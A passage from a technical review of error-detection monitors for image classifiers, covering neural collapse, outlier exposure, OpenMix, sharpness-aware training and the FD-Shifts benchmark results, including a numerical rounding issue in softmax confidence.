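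The baselines are an even greater problem. MSP scored 50.5%, but its AUROC is usually above 90% on CIFAR-10 networks about as accurate as this one (94%). The paper attributes the low scores to right and wrong predictions coming from the same data source, but that was also true in Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests, where MSP ranked errors well. A mistake in computing the baselines or an unusual selection of images seems more likely, and either would make the reported advantage meaningless. The 90.9% run would show no gain over a normal MSP result.

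There are other reasons to doubt the result. The detector's training and evaluation both used natural errors from the CIFAR-10 validation set, so it could have memorised some of the answers if the two sets of images overlapped. Removing the Fourier features raised AUROC from 90.9% to 95.8% in the one run tested, which suggests that the detector's performance did not come from spectral drift. The method scored 51.9% on a ResNet-18.

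### Which layers reveal errors

The clearest evidence for earlier layers comes from networks whose training had been corrupted. Kaya and colleagues studied a CIFAR-10 network with a backdoor, a hidden rule that made it label almost any picture containing a small white square as "dog". On pictures with the square, the fourth internal classifier was right 87% of the time and the final layer only 12%. Similarly, the probes of Chen and colleagues improved on the softmax output only when some of the training labels were wrong.

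It is less clear that earlier layers help with ordinary errors. In *Rethinking the Use of Vision Transformers for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025), classifiers trained on different layers of a pretrained network misclassified largely different pictures. This suggests that the layers contain complementary information, but it does not show that the final classifier's confidence doesn't already reflect it. Dissector also uses many layers, yet in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* it did slightly worse than MSP on ambiguous digits (AUROC 0.95 against 0.96). Its clearest gain over MSP was on pictures of clothing that an attacker had altered (0.68 against 0.61).

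Using more layers can also make a monitor worse. Xiao and colleagues compared three ways to choose SelfChecker's layers for a VGG-16 on Fashion-MNIST, without the second check.

| Layers used | Errors flagged | Correct predictions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Selected on validation data | 50.7% | 3.5% |
| Random, same number | 44.8% | 5.1% |
| All | 33.4% | 2.5% |

The selected layers did better than randomly chosen ones on both measures, and using all the layers missed many more errors. The experiment did not test the last hidden layer alone, so it does not show how much the other layers added. Henzinger and colleagues made that comparison for their boxes on MNIST. Requiring several layers to accept an input helped when the network was trained on only a few of the ten digits, but the last hidden layer alone was about as good when the network was trained on most of them.

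*From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (Nakaya, Higuchi and Ishida, 2026) tested whether internal features help detect the errors of object detectors, which locate and label the objects in a picture, beyond what the outputs provide. It compared an error estimator trained on the detector's outputs and the position and size of each predicted object with another trained on the same information plus internal features. Averaged over types of error, the features improved error detection in 15 of 16 conditions, which varied the data set, the random seeds and the amount of training data. They helped in all 16 conditions with objects that were not there, duplicate detections and badly placed outlines, but in only two with wrong class labels, the closest equivalent to an image classifier's mistakes.

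## OpenMix and related training methods: changing the features themselves

Most of the monitors described so far use the features of an already trained classifier to detect errors. Some researchers instead change the training to better separate wrong predictions from right ones, and usually keep MSP as the monitor. Their results therefore show whether changing the features improves MSP's ranking, not whether features reveal errors that MSP misses.

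### How training can erase the distance

Late in training, a classifier's features tend towards a very regular arrangement, which researchers call neural collapse. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, list its four parts:

- The features of all training examples in a class converge on the class mean.
- The class means spread out evenly around their common centre, at equal distances from it and at equal angles to each other.
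- The final layer's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
- The classifier ends up choosing the class with the nearest mean.

With $C$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class means, measured from the centre, approaches $-1/(C-1)$. For ten classes this is $-1/9$, an angle of about 96 degrees. Full collapse requires training well after the network classifies every training example correctly, but partial collapse appears earlier.

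Neural collapse describes training examples, and the features of new pictures can lie elsewhere. A distance monitor works if wrong predictions lie further from the mean of the predicted class than correct ones do. Suppose this distance averages 1 for correct predictions and 2 for wrong ones, and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups. AUROC is then 0.92. Dividing every distance by ten would not change AUROC, because the ranking would stay the same. But if training shrinks the gap between the averages to 0.1 and leaves the standard deviation at 0.5, AUROC falls to 0.56. If every picture lies exactly on the mean of its predicted class, all distances are zero and AUROC is 0.5.

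In feature collapse, different inputs receive the same features. Suppose a classifier receives two measurements of an animal, the pointedness of its ears and the length of its snout. A typical cat is at (9, 2) and a typical dog at (2, 8). Ear pointedness alone separates nearly all the training examples, so the network may learn it as its only feature. A German shepherd at (9, 8) is 6 units from the typical cat in the original measurements, which a monitor could detect, but the distance in the feature space is zero. The network therefore labels the shepherd "cat" with the same confidence as the typical cat, and no monitor that uses only this feature can detect the error.

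In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) found severe compression in networks trained on a single kind of image, such as tissue slides or satellite photographs. The training objective doesn't reward a network for keeping information that is the same for every class. On six of their eight data sets, the 2,048 penultimate features of a ResNet-50 had only about as many effective dimensions as there were classes. The paper proves that when the features of familiar and unfamiliar images are compressed this way, distances and MSP both become insensitive to a change in the kind of image. The proof and the experiments concern OOD detection, so they don't show how much compression harms the detection of ordinary errors.

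Neural collapse can also help OOD detection. Kim and Yoon observed that familiar pictures lie close to one class mean and far from all the others, while unfamiliar pictures have class distances that differ less. Adding the variance of these distances to a Mahalanobis score improved OOD detection on all three of their benchmarks. But when a misclassified picture lies near the wrong class mean, its distances differ as much as those of a correctly classified picture, so adding the variance may not improve error detection.

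### Training on outliers

A common way to improve OOD detection is outlier exposure, which trains the classifier on ordinary pictures together with outliers, pictures that belong to none of its classes. It minimises

$$L = E_{\text{in}}[-\log p_y(x)] + \lambda\,E_{\text{out}}[\text{KL}(U \,\|\, p(\tilde{x}))]$$

where $x$ is an ordinary picture with label $y$, and $\tilde{x}$ is an outlier. The second term measures how far the probabilities for the outlier are from $U$, which gives every class the same probability.

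*OpenMix* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this training also helps MSP find errors. The outliers were 300,000 natural images, none from CIFAR classes. The table gives the AUROC of MSP after standard training and after outlier exposure. The OOD columns are averages over six sets of unfamiliar pictures.

| Classifier and data | OOD, standard | OOD, outlier exposure | Errors, standard | Errors, outlier exposure |
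|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 0.899 | 0.980 | 0.901 | 0.900 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.923 | 0.986 | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.916 | 0.982 | 0.931 | 0.914 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 0.742 | 0.863 | 0.849 | 0.838 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.780 | 0.901 | 0.885 | 0.864 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.768 | 0.885 | 0.862 | 0.843 |

Outlier exposure made OOD detection much better in every case, but it never improved error detection and usually made it worse. Even where AUROC hardly changed, the monitor could accept more errors at a practical threshold. With the WideResNet on CIFAR-10, a threshold that accepted 95% of correct predictions also accepted 30% of errors after standard training and 39% after outlier exposure.

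Zhu and colleagues give two related reasons why outlier exposure makes misclassified inputs harder to detect. First, it lowers the network's confidence in its correct predictions, bringing it closer to the network's confidence in its errors. Second, it compresses the features, which they measure as a drop in the ratio of the average distance between examples of the same class to the average distance between class means. Tighter classes leave more room between them for unfamiliar pictures, but misclassified pictures come from familiar classes and lie much closer to the correctly classified ones, so compression can push the two groups together. Outlier exposure changes the output probabilities as well as the features, so we can't tell from the experiment which change makes detection worse.

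Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, add a reason that would apply even to ideal monitors. Suppose passing a prediction to a person costs a fraction $c$ of what an error costs. The best error monitor accepts a prediction if

$$\max_y P(y \mid x) \ge 1-c$$

If a fraction $\pi$ of all inputs is familiar, the best OOD detector accepts an input if

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{in})}{p(x \mid \text{out})} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

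Suppose a handwritten shape is a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 9 with probability 0.4. If $c$ is 0.1, the error monitor rejects it because 0.6 is below 0.9, but the OOD detector accepts it if such shapes are common in the training data.

The same paper shows that training can worsen the ranking without lowering accuracy. Label smoothing trains a network to give the correct class slightly less than full probability, which can improve calibration. A WideResNet on CIFAR-10 was 95.9% accurate with or without label smoothing, but label smoothing lowered MSP's AUROC for detecting errors from 0.931 to 0.836.

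### How OpenMix works

OpenMix changes both the outliers and what the network learns to predict for them. A classifier with $k$ classes gets an extra class, $k+1$, for outliers. The method then blends each outlier $\tilde{x}$ with an ordinary training picture $x$, pixel by pixel, and blends their labels in the same proportion:

$$\check{x} = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)\tilde{x}, \qquad \check{y} = \lambda e_y + (1-\lambda)e_{k+1}$$

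Here $e_y$ is a target of 1 for class $y$ and 0 for every other class. The proportion $\lambda$ is random and usually between 0.3 and 0.7. The training loss is

$$L = E_{\text{in}}[-\log p_y(x)] + \gamma\,E_{\text{mix}}\big[-\lambda \log p_y(\check{x}) - (1-\lambda)\log p_{k+1}(\check{x})\big]$$

where $\gamma$ sets the weight of the blends and is 1 in the CIFAR experiments.

If a blend is 60% cat and 40% outlier, the loss is lowest when the network assigns 0.6 to cat, 0.4 to the extra class and 0 to every other class. Outlier exposure instead trains a ten-class network to assign a probability of 0.1 to each class when it sees an unblended outlier. After training, the OpenMix classifier ignores the extra class when it chooses a label, and the monitor's score is the largest probability among the original classes.

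The idea is that ordinary training puts few examples in the sparse regions around each class, so nothing stops the network from being confident there. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for an idealised bell-shaped class with blends on either side of it, adding the blends puts more training examples far from the class centre. They do not prove that errors fall in the same regions. The experiments support the idea more directly. OpenMix made the features of each class less compact, and even blending with random noise improved error detection, though less than blending with real outlier pictures.

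A test with ResNet-110 shows that OpenMix needs both the extra class and the blending. The version without the extra class spread the outlier's share of the target evenly over the known classes.

| Training | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.901 | 94.3% | 0.849 | 73.3% |
| Extra class, outliers not blended | 0.912 | 94.0% | 0.855 | 71.4% |
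| Blended outliers, no extra class | 0.871 | 93.8% | 0.825 | 72.6% |
| OpenMix | 0.921 | 95.0% | 0.858 | 75.8% |

The extra class alone raised AUROC but lowered accuracy. On CIFAR-100 it also worsened AURC, from 0.089 with standard training to 0.094. Blending alone did worse than standard training on every measure, which fits the view that spreading probability over the known classes is harmful.

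### Separating accuracy from ranking

OpenMix improved accuracy and the ranking of errors with all three networks on both data sets. In the last two columns, the threshold accepts 95% of the correct predictions.

| Classifier and data | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, OpenMix | AUROC, standard | AUROC, OpenMix | Errors accepted, standard | Errors accepted, OpenMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 94.3% | 95.0% | 0.901 | 0.921 | 43.3% | 39.6% |
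| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 95.9% | 97.2% | 0.931 | 0.948 | 30.2% | 22.1% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 95.5% | 0.931 | 0.936 | 38.6% | 33.6% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 73.3% | 75.8% | 0.849 | 0.858 | 65.7% | 64.2% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 80.8% | 82.6% | 0.885 | 0.891 | 56.6% | 55.0% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.0% | 79.0% | 0.862 | 0.875 | 62.8% | 62.2% |

With standard training, the WideResNet on CIFAR-10 made about 409 errors on 10,000 test pictures, and the monitor accepted 123 of them. With OpenMix, it made 284 errors, and the monitor accepted 63. If the monitor had still accepted 30.2% of the errors, it would have accepted 86. So the more accurate classifier accounts for about 37 of the 60 accepted errors avoided, and the better ranking accounts for 23.

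AUGRC, which depends only on accuracy and AUROC, allows the same calculation over all thresholds. Higher accuracy accounts for about half of the improvement for ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, and for roughly 60% to 86% in the other five cases. OpenMix also improves the ranking, but users benefit mostly because the classifier makes fewer mistakes.

The paper's comparison with ConfidNet mixes the two effects in the same way. With VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-100, OpenMix and ConfidNet had nearly the same AUROC (0.875 and 0.872), but their AURC values were much further apart (0.073 and 0.108). The ConfidNet results came from Corbière and colleagues' own classifier, however, and the gap between AURC and e-AURC implies that this classifier misclassified about 33% of the images, compared with 26% for the OpenMix classifier.

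OpenMix also raised the WideResNet's average accuracy from 75.6% to 88.3% on CIFAR-10 pictures altered with noise, blur, weather effects and other changes, and its AUROC for detecting errors on them from 0.833 to 0.904. For detecting pictures from unfamiliar classes, OpenMix with the same network had an AUROC of 0.969, better than standard training but below the 0.986 of outlier exposure.

### Flatter minima

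The same research group found a training method that improves the ranking more than OpenMix does and needs no outliers. The method is based on an effect they call "reliable overfitting", in which accuracy on test images keeps rising towards the end of training while the AUROC of MSP falls. They saw this with a ResNet-110 and with other networks and data sets. The timing resembles that of neural collapse, but that alone does not show that collapse causes the fall in AUROC.

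To address this, Zhu and colleagues look for a flat minimum, a set of weights where small changes barely affect the training loss. Suppose two networks each have one weight $w$, and their losses are $10w^2$ and $0.1w^2$. Both losses are zero at $w = 0$. Moving the weight by 0.1 raises the first loss, which has the sharper minimum, to 0.1, but raises the second to only 0.001. Zhu and colleagues reason that a correct prediction stays correct under small weight changes only if the correct class is well ahead of the others, so flat minima should give correct predictions a larger lead.

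They combine two existing methods. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) averages the network's weights at several points late in training. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) first moves the weights $\theta$ a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that increases the loss fastest, and then uses the gradient at that point to update the original weights:

$$\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L(\theta)\rVert}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\nabla L(\theta+\epsilon)$$

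where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Accuracy, ResNet-110 | AUROC, ResNet-110 | Accuracy, WideResNet | AUROC, WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.3% | 0.901 | 95.9% | 0.931 |
| OpenMix | 95.0% | 0.921 | 97.2% | 0.948 |
| SWA | 94.1% | 0.938 | 96.3% | 0.956 |
| SAM | 94.8% | 0.942 | 96.5% | 0.945 |
| SWA and SAM | 94.4% | 0.941 | 96.6% | 0.957 |

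SWA gives the clearest evidence of a better ranking. It made ResNet-110 slightly less accurate, adding about 20 errors to the original 570, yet AUROC rose by 0.037. The extra errors would have raised AUROC only to 0.905 even if the monitor had ranked all of them below every correct prediction. Combining SWA and SAM also gave a higher AUROC than OpenMix on CIFAR-100 with all three networks (0.874 against 0.858 with ResNet-110). OpenMix was more accurate in most of these comparisons. Adding it to SWA and SAM improved results further on CIFAR-10, lowering AURC from 0.0053 to 0.0039 for ResNet-110.

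*Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023), an earlier version of the work, found that the combination generally ranked errors better than a method that trains confidence to follow how often the network got each picture right during training. It is less clear why flat minima help. The later paper supports the method with a bound on a network's expected loss that is tighter when the minimum is flat, but a lower loss on new pictures doesn't guarantee that the remaining errors get low confidence.

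### Preserving distances between inputs

Another way to prevent feature collapse is to limit how much the network can shrink the distance between two inputs. Spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) and Deep Deterministic Uncertainty both do this. *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection* describes how they use spectral normalisation, which limits how far a layer's weights can stretch a vector.

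This limit also helps to keep inputs apart in a residual network, where each block adds a correction $g(x)$ to its input $x$. If the correction changes by at most a factor $a$ of any change in the input, with $a$ below 1, then the outputs $h$ and $h'$ for two inputs satisfy

$$(1-a)\lVert x-x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert h-h'\rVert \;\le\; (1+a)\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

When $a$ is 0.5, two blocks change the distance between the German shepherd and the typical cat from 6 to between 1.5 and 13.5, so the two animals can't receive identical features. But the guarantee weakens quickly with depth, and after ten blocks the lower limit is about a thousandth of the original distance.

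SNGP replaces the final layer with an approximate Gaussian process, which becomes less certain as an input moves away from the training examples. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty uses Mukhoti and colleagues' density model, which does not identify ambiguous inputs from familiar classes, even though many ordinary errors occur on such inputs. The evidence for both methods mainly concerns unfamiliar inputs. Preserving distances between inputs also keeps differences that are irrelevant to the label, such as a photograph's background, so a monitor must still distinguish the differences that are associated with errors from those that are not.

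### Pretraining, distillation and contrastive learning

Many image classifiers start from features learned on a larger data set. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, examined how this and other training choices affect MSP across 523 ImageNet classifiers. They compared pairs of models that differed only in one training method, and used AUROC to measure how well MSP ranks correct predictions above errors, as independently of accuracy as possible.

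Distillation, which trains a network to reproduce another network's output probabilities, improved AUROC in almost every pair. Its median gain was the largest, ahead of pretraining on a bigger image collection, training on deliberately altered images and using partly labelled data. Some of the distilled networks ranked errors better than the networks they had learned from, but the study doesn't explain why.

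Pretraining was neither necessary nor sufficient for ranking errors well. The best model, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k (a larger version of ImageNet), had an AUROC of 0.885. A bigger transformer, pretrained on about four billion images and designed for good uncertainty estimates, reached 0.877. Some transformers ranked errors very well without pretraining, including at least one trained with SAM. Other transformers did worse despite similar amounts of data, and the researchers could not identify why the successful training worked.

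A network's accuracy was a poor guide to how well it ranked correct predictions above wrong ones. In the DLA family of networks, AUROC rose as the models became larger and more accurate, but in the XCiT family it fell. EfficientNet-V2-XL was more accurate overall than the SAM-trained transformer, but no threshold on its MSP brought accuracy among the accepted predictions above 95%. The transformer exceeded 95% at any threshold that accepted fewer than half of the pictures.

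*Learning Sample Difficulty from Pre-trained Models for Reliable Prediction* (2023) uses pretrained models to estimate how difficult each training image is, and adjusts a penalty on overconfidence accordingly. At the same rejection rate, accuracy among the accepted predictions was much higher than with ordinary training. On ImageNet, this advantage disappeared when every image got the same penalty, so the gain came from the difficulty estimates.

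The evidence on contrastive learning is weaker. This kind of training gives matching items similar features and other items different ones. Galil and colleagues reported that the best version of CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions, was better calibrated than 96% of the other models. But calibration doesn't measure how well confidence ranks correct predictions above errors. CLIP also differs from ordinary ImageNet classifiers in its data and labels, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the contrastive objective.

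The evidence here on self-supervised training, which learns from images without labels, concerns OOD detection. The survey *Self-supervised Learning* (2020) reports that networks trained this way were better than fully supervised ones at detecting unfamiliar pictures that closely resemble the training data.

Yang and colleagues used self-supervised features to reverse the compression they had found. During training, an extra output learns to predict the features of DINOv2, a large self-supervised model, with the directions that separate the classes removed from those features. The extra output is not needed after training. On a set of yoga pictures with four training classes, the number of effective feature dimensions rose from 4.5 to 47. Across the eight data sets, the share of pictures from other domains accepted by a nearest-neighbour monitor that accepted 95% of familiar pictures fell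 by 12.9 percentage points, while classification accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly. Starting from pretrained features was not enough, because ordinary fine-tuning compressed them again. These experiments tested the detection of OOD inputs, not of misclassified inputs from familiar classes.

### Classifiers with several kinds of input

OpenMix blends pictures, but some classifiers combine several kinds of input, such as video and a record of how each pixel moves (optical flow). Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) developed a training method for these classifiers in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*. They found that, in four action-video datasets, confidence in the combined prediction was often lower than confidence in the prediction from at least one input alone, and that this happened much more often when the combined prediction was wrong.

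Their method, ACR, adds a penalty for such drops. With two inputs,

$$L_{\text{acl}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\max(0, c_1-c)+\max(0, c_2-c)\big]$$

where $c$ is the combined confidence, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the confidences from each input alone. If video gives 0.9, optical flow 0.6 and the combination 0.7, the penalty is 0.1. The network can reduce it by raising the combined confidence or by lowering the confidence from video. This carries a risk, because a drop in combined confidence is itself a warning of error, and the penalty trains the network to avoid it.

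ACR also creates artificial outliers by swapping some features of one input with features of the other. As in OpenMix, an extra class receives part of the label, and its share grows with the number of swapped features. The method needs no outside pictures, and the swapped features imitate inputs that contradict each other, a common problem in such systems.

ACR's largest improvements over the best earlier methods were 9.58% in AURC, 1.63% in AUROC and 15.45% in the share of errors accepted. Accuracy also rose, so part of the AURC gain probably comes from fewer errors. ACR was tested on misclassification detection, but its final monitor is again MSP.

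### Feature geometry as a sign of failure

Two recent studies use the geometry of a classifier's features to predict failure without changing its training. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, trained many networks on one set of classes and tested how well a linear classifier could use their features to recognise new classes. Networks with nearly the same accuracy on the original classes often performed very differently on the new ones. Networks tended to do worse on the new classes if their features for each original class occupied fewer effective dimensions.

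The pattern also appeared in 20 ImageNet architectures, each available with older and newer weights. The newer weights were always more accurate on ImageNet. When the older weights had higher-dimensional class features and scored higher on a related measure of separability than the newer ones, they tended to do better on new data sets. These measures can help with choosing between models, but they do not identify which individual predictions are wrong.

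Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, do rank individual predictions, so that testers with a limited budget can find errors sooner. Their method keeps 30 versions of the network saved during training. It chooses them by how evenly the final layer's class weights are spread, which is one sign of neural collapse, and makes the selection varied. It then measures how much the class probabilities for each input differ between these versions and the final network:

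$$\text{TVD}(x) = \frac{1}{2|S|}\sum_{m\in S}\sum_{c}\big|p_c^{(m)}(x)-p_c^{\text{final}}(x)\big|$$

where $S$ is the set of saved versions. If the final network gives 0.9 to cat and 0.1 to dog, and an earlier version gives 0.4 and 0.6, that version contributes a difference of 0.5. The method adds this instability to a score that is high when the final network's two largest probabilities are close.

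Wrong predictions were clearly less stable than correct ones on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The method beat its competitors by 1.5% to 16.6% on a measure of how early errors appear in the ranking. It uses neural collapse only to choose saved networks, and computes the error score only from output probabilities. This suggests that a network's outputs from earlier in training can reveal errors that its final confidence misses, but the experiments did not test whether the final network's features could reveal them too.

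## FD-Shifts: testing monitors when the data change

Most experiments described so far tested monitors on pictures from the same source as the training data. In use, a classifier often receives pictures from other sources, such as a new hospital or a camera in a different forest. Jaeger and colleagues built FD-Shifts, a benchmark for image classifiers, to measure how well monitors detect errors after such changes. It was the first to compare monitors from four fields that had mostly tested their methods separately: misclassification detection, OOD detection, selective classification and uncertainty estimation.

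In an earlier benchmark, Ferreira and colleagues tested three monitors, one each for a network's input, hidden layers and output, on 79 data sets with noisy, altered or unfamiliar pictures. They found the monitors no more accurate than a random one. FD-Shifts covers more monitors and reports results separately for each kind of change.

### The kinds of change

Suppose a classifier has learned to tell apes from bears. A blurred photograph of an ape is a corruption shift. A photograph of a kind of ape missing from the training data is a sub-class shift. In both cases the label "ape" is still correct, and the classifier may well give it. A picture of a meerkat is a new-class shift, because any label the classifier can give is wrong. A picture of a house number is also a new-class shift, but it is much less like the training data.

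Jaeger and colleagues trained classifiers on six data sets and tested them on ordinary pictures and on changed ones.

| Training data | Contents | Changed test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Everyday objects and animals | 15 corruptions at five strengths; pictures from other data sets |
| CIFAR-100 | The same, in 100 classes | As for CIFAR-10; also new sub-classes of broader categories |
| SVHN | House numbers | Digits left out of training; pictures from other data sets |
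| iWildCam | Wild animals, photographed by automatic cameras | New cameras; species left out of training |
| CAMELYON-17 | Tissue samples with and without tumours | New hospital |
| BREEDS | 13 broad categories made from ImageNet | New sub-classes |

FD-Shifts compared MSP with other scores computed from the output, such as the largest logit, and with Monte Carlo dropout, averaged over 50 runs. It also included ConfidNet, the second network that predicts errors from a classifier's features; DeepGamblers, which trains the classifier with an extra option to abstain; and a method by DeVries and Taylor that trains a confidence output alongside the classifier. All these monitors worked with convolutional networks.

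The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class. Jaeger and colleagues tested it only on a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, the kind of network that had given the best results in earlier work. To keep the comparison fair, they also computed the softmax scores on the transformer. They did not test Trust Score, SelfChecker or activation boxes, so FD-Shifts gives no evidence about how well those monitors work when the data change.

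### One score for every test

Jaeger and colleagues score every test with AURC, which works for any monitor. It reflects changes in the classifier's accuracy and depends on the classifier's actual errors, not on whether a picture is unusual. They report AURC multiplied by 1,000, so a value of 62.3 means an average error rate of 6.2% among the accepted predictions.

The new-class tests mix pictures from familiar classes with pictures from new ones, and every prediction on a new class counts as an error. Jaeger and colleagues first remove the familiar pictures that the classifier gets wrong, so the tests measure only new-class detection. Even a good monitor has a high AURC here because so many predictions are errors. When the researchers mixed house numbers into the CIFAR-100 test, only 20.6% of predictions were correct. A perfect ranking would have had an AURC of about 469, and MSP had 533.

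### Softmax was hard to beat

None of the published methods beat the softmax baselines across the whole range of failures. The table gives AURC times 1,000 for the two monitors based on hidden features and for MSP on the same type of network.

| Test pictures | MSP, convolutional | ConfidNet, convolutional | MSP, transformer | Mahalanobis, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, ordinary | 62.3 | 143 | 86.1 | 188 |
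| iWildCam, new cameras | 69.5 | 144 | 70.6 | 170 |
| BREEDS, ordinary | 8.19 | 8.30 | 1.89 | 4.71 |
| BREEDS, new sub-classes | 175 | 176 | 105 | 159 |
| CAMELYON, ordinary | 10.1 | 5.04 | 0.09 | 1.23 |
| CAMELYON, new hospital | 143 | 132 | 62.5 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 5.62 | 5.32 | 0.95 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 93.0 | 88.8 | 9.77 | 16.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 70.2 | 72.7 | 14.2 | 21.4 |
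| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 289 | 290 | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet pictures added | 321 | 285 | 255 | 222 |
| SVHN, new digits added | 132 | 132 | 147 | 124 |

ConfidNet's worst result was on iWildCam, where it scored 143. The convolutional network was right about 76% of the time, so a perfect ranking would have scored about 31 and a random one about 238. The classifier was almost equally accurate with ConfidNet and with MSP, so the difference between their scores came from the ranking, with an AUROC of 0.71 for ConfidNet and 0.89 for MSP. ConfidNet trained for only eight passes through the iWildCam data, compared with 220 for CIFAR. But it did well on CAMELYON after only four passes, so short training alone does not explain the poor result.

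The Mahalanobis distance was worse than MSP on every test without new classes. On ordinary iWildCam pictures, its AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.87 for MSP.

The headline result takes into account two softmax baselines, MSP from a single run and MSP averaged over dropout runs. On CIFAR-10, ConfidNet beat single-run MSP but not the dropout version, which scored 5.23 on ordinary pictures and 81.4 on corrupted ones. But the dropout version wasn't reliable everywhere either. With the transformer, it scored 304 at the new CAMELYON hospital, worse than the 62.5 for single-run MSP, mainly because the dropout version of the classifier was much less accurate there.

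Choosing a threshold is also harder when the data change. In one experiment, Jaeger and colleagues set ConfidNet's threshold on ordinary CIFAR-100 pictures so that at most 15% of the accepted predictions would be wrong. The error rate stayed within that limit on other ordinary pictures, but corruptions eventually pushed it above 15%. So even a monitor that ranks predictions well on changed data can accept too many errors if its threshold was set on the old data.

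### Where hidden features helped

CAMELYON gives the clearest evidence in the benchmark that features can reveal errors that confidence does not. The classifier was 94.0% accurate with either monitor, but ConfidNet had an AUROC of 0.96 and MSP had 0.89. CAMELYON has only two classes, so the softmax output contains one independent number, which may leave more information for the features to add. But ConfidNet may also have learned that one of the two labels is wrong more often. A monitor trained on the output alone could learn that too, but FD-Shifts doesn't include one.

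Most of ConfidNet's advantage disappeared at the new hospital, where its AUROC was 0.74 and MSP's was 0.71. DeepGamblers had done even better than ConfidNet on ordinary CAMELYON images, with an AURC of 4.08 for its own confidence score and 4.30 for its dropout-averaged softmax score. Its classifier was more accurate on those images. At the new hospital, the two AURCs rose to 218 and 273, far worse than MSP's.

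The CIFAR-100 result also understates what the features contributed. Jaeger and colleagues chose each monitor's training settings on validation data, so the two monitors used different networks. MSP scored 70.2 (lower is better) on a network with 75.1% accuracy, and ConfidNet scored 72.7 on one with 73.3%. In a separate test on a network that was also 73.3% accurate, MSP scored 77.4, so ConfidNet ranked the errors better at equal accuracy. In practice, MSP is still the better choice for anyone free to choose the network.

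The Mahalanobis distance did well on some new classes, such as digits that the SVHN classifier had never seen. This fits the earlier evidence that distances are better at finding unfamiliar pictures than wrong predictions. But the Mahalanobis distance did worse than MSP on new iWildCam species (360 against 267) and when house numbers were mixed into the CIFAR-100 test (470 against 456).

### When the computer rounds confidence to one

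Jaeger and colleagues found a numerical error that can make MSP look worse than it is. Suppose the largest logit leads the second by 18 for one picture and by 30 for another, and the other classes hardly matter. MSP is then about $1 - 1.5\times10^{-8}$ for the first picture and $1 - 9\times10^{-14}$ for the second. Neural networks usually compute with 32-bit numbers, which round both values to exactly 1, so the monitor cannot rank the two predictions by confidence. With 64-bit numbers, the two values remain different.

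The error matters most for accurate networks, which are often extremely confident. The table shows how often rounding occurred with the transformer and how it affected the AUROC of MSP.

| Data | Rounding error rate, 32-bit | AUROC, 32-bit | AUROC, 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82% | 0.859 | 0.949 |
| BREEDS | 53% | 0.889 | 0.944 |
| SVHN | 47% | 0.836 | 0.881 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30% | 0.901 | 0.903 |

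Rounding in the softmax function can make MSP look worse than monitors that compute scores directly from features or logits, because those scores don't pass through the softmax. On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.904 and ranked errors clearly worse than MSP, but it would have appeared better if MSP had been computed at 32-bit precision. The same happened with AURC, where lower is better. The Mahalanobis distance scored 1.48, while MSP scored 3.48 at 32-bit precision and 0.95 when computed correctly.

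Converting the logits to 64-bit numbers before applying softmax avoids the problem, and Jaeger and colleagues did this for their main results. Dividing the logits by a temperature first also helps, because it reduces the gap between the largest logit and the others. With the convolutional networks, the error had little effect at 32 bits. Storing their logits as 16-bit numbers to save disk space did more harm, lowering the AUROC on BREEDS from 0.922 to 0.899.

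### The pretrained transformer was mainly more accurate

The transformer had a lower AURC than the convolutional networks on every ordinary test set except iWildCam. Jaeger and colleagues attribute this to its higher accuracy, since overall it ranked errors about as well as the convolutional networks did.

On CIFAR-100, for example, accuracy rose from 75.1% to 91.6%, while the AUROC of MSP rose only from 0.874 to 0.903. The higher accuracy alone accounts for about 95% of the improvement in AUGRC. On SVHN, the transformer was more accurate but ranked its errors worse. On CAMELYON, however, AUROC rose more, from 0.89 to 0.98.

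The comparison cannot separate the effect of the transformer's design from that of its pretraining, and the convolutional networks were fairly small. The BREEDS result needs particular caution because its pictures come from ImageNet, so the transformer's pretraining data probably included the sub-classes that were supposed to be new.

### Averaging undetected errors with AUGRC

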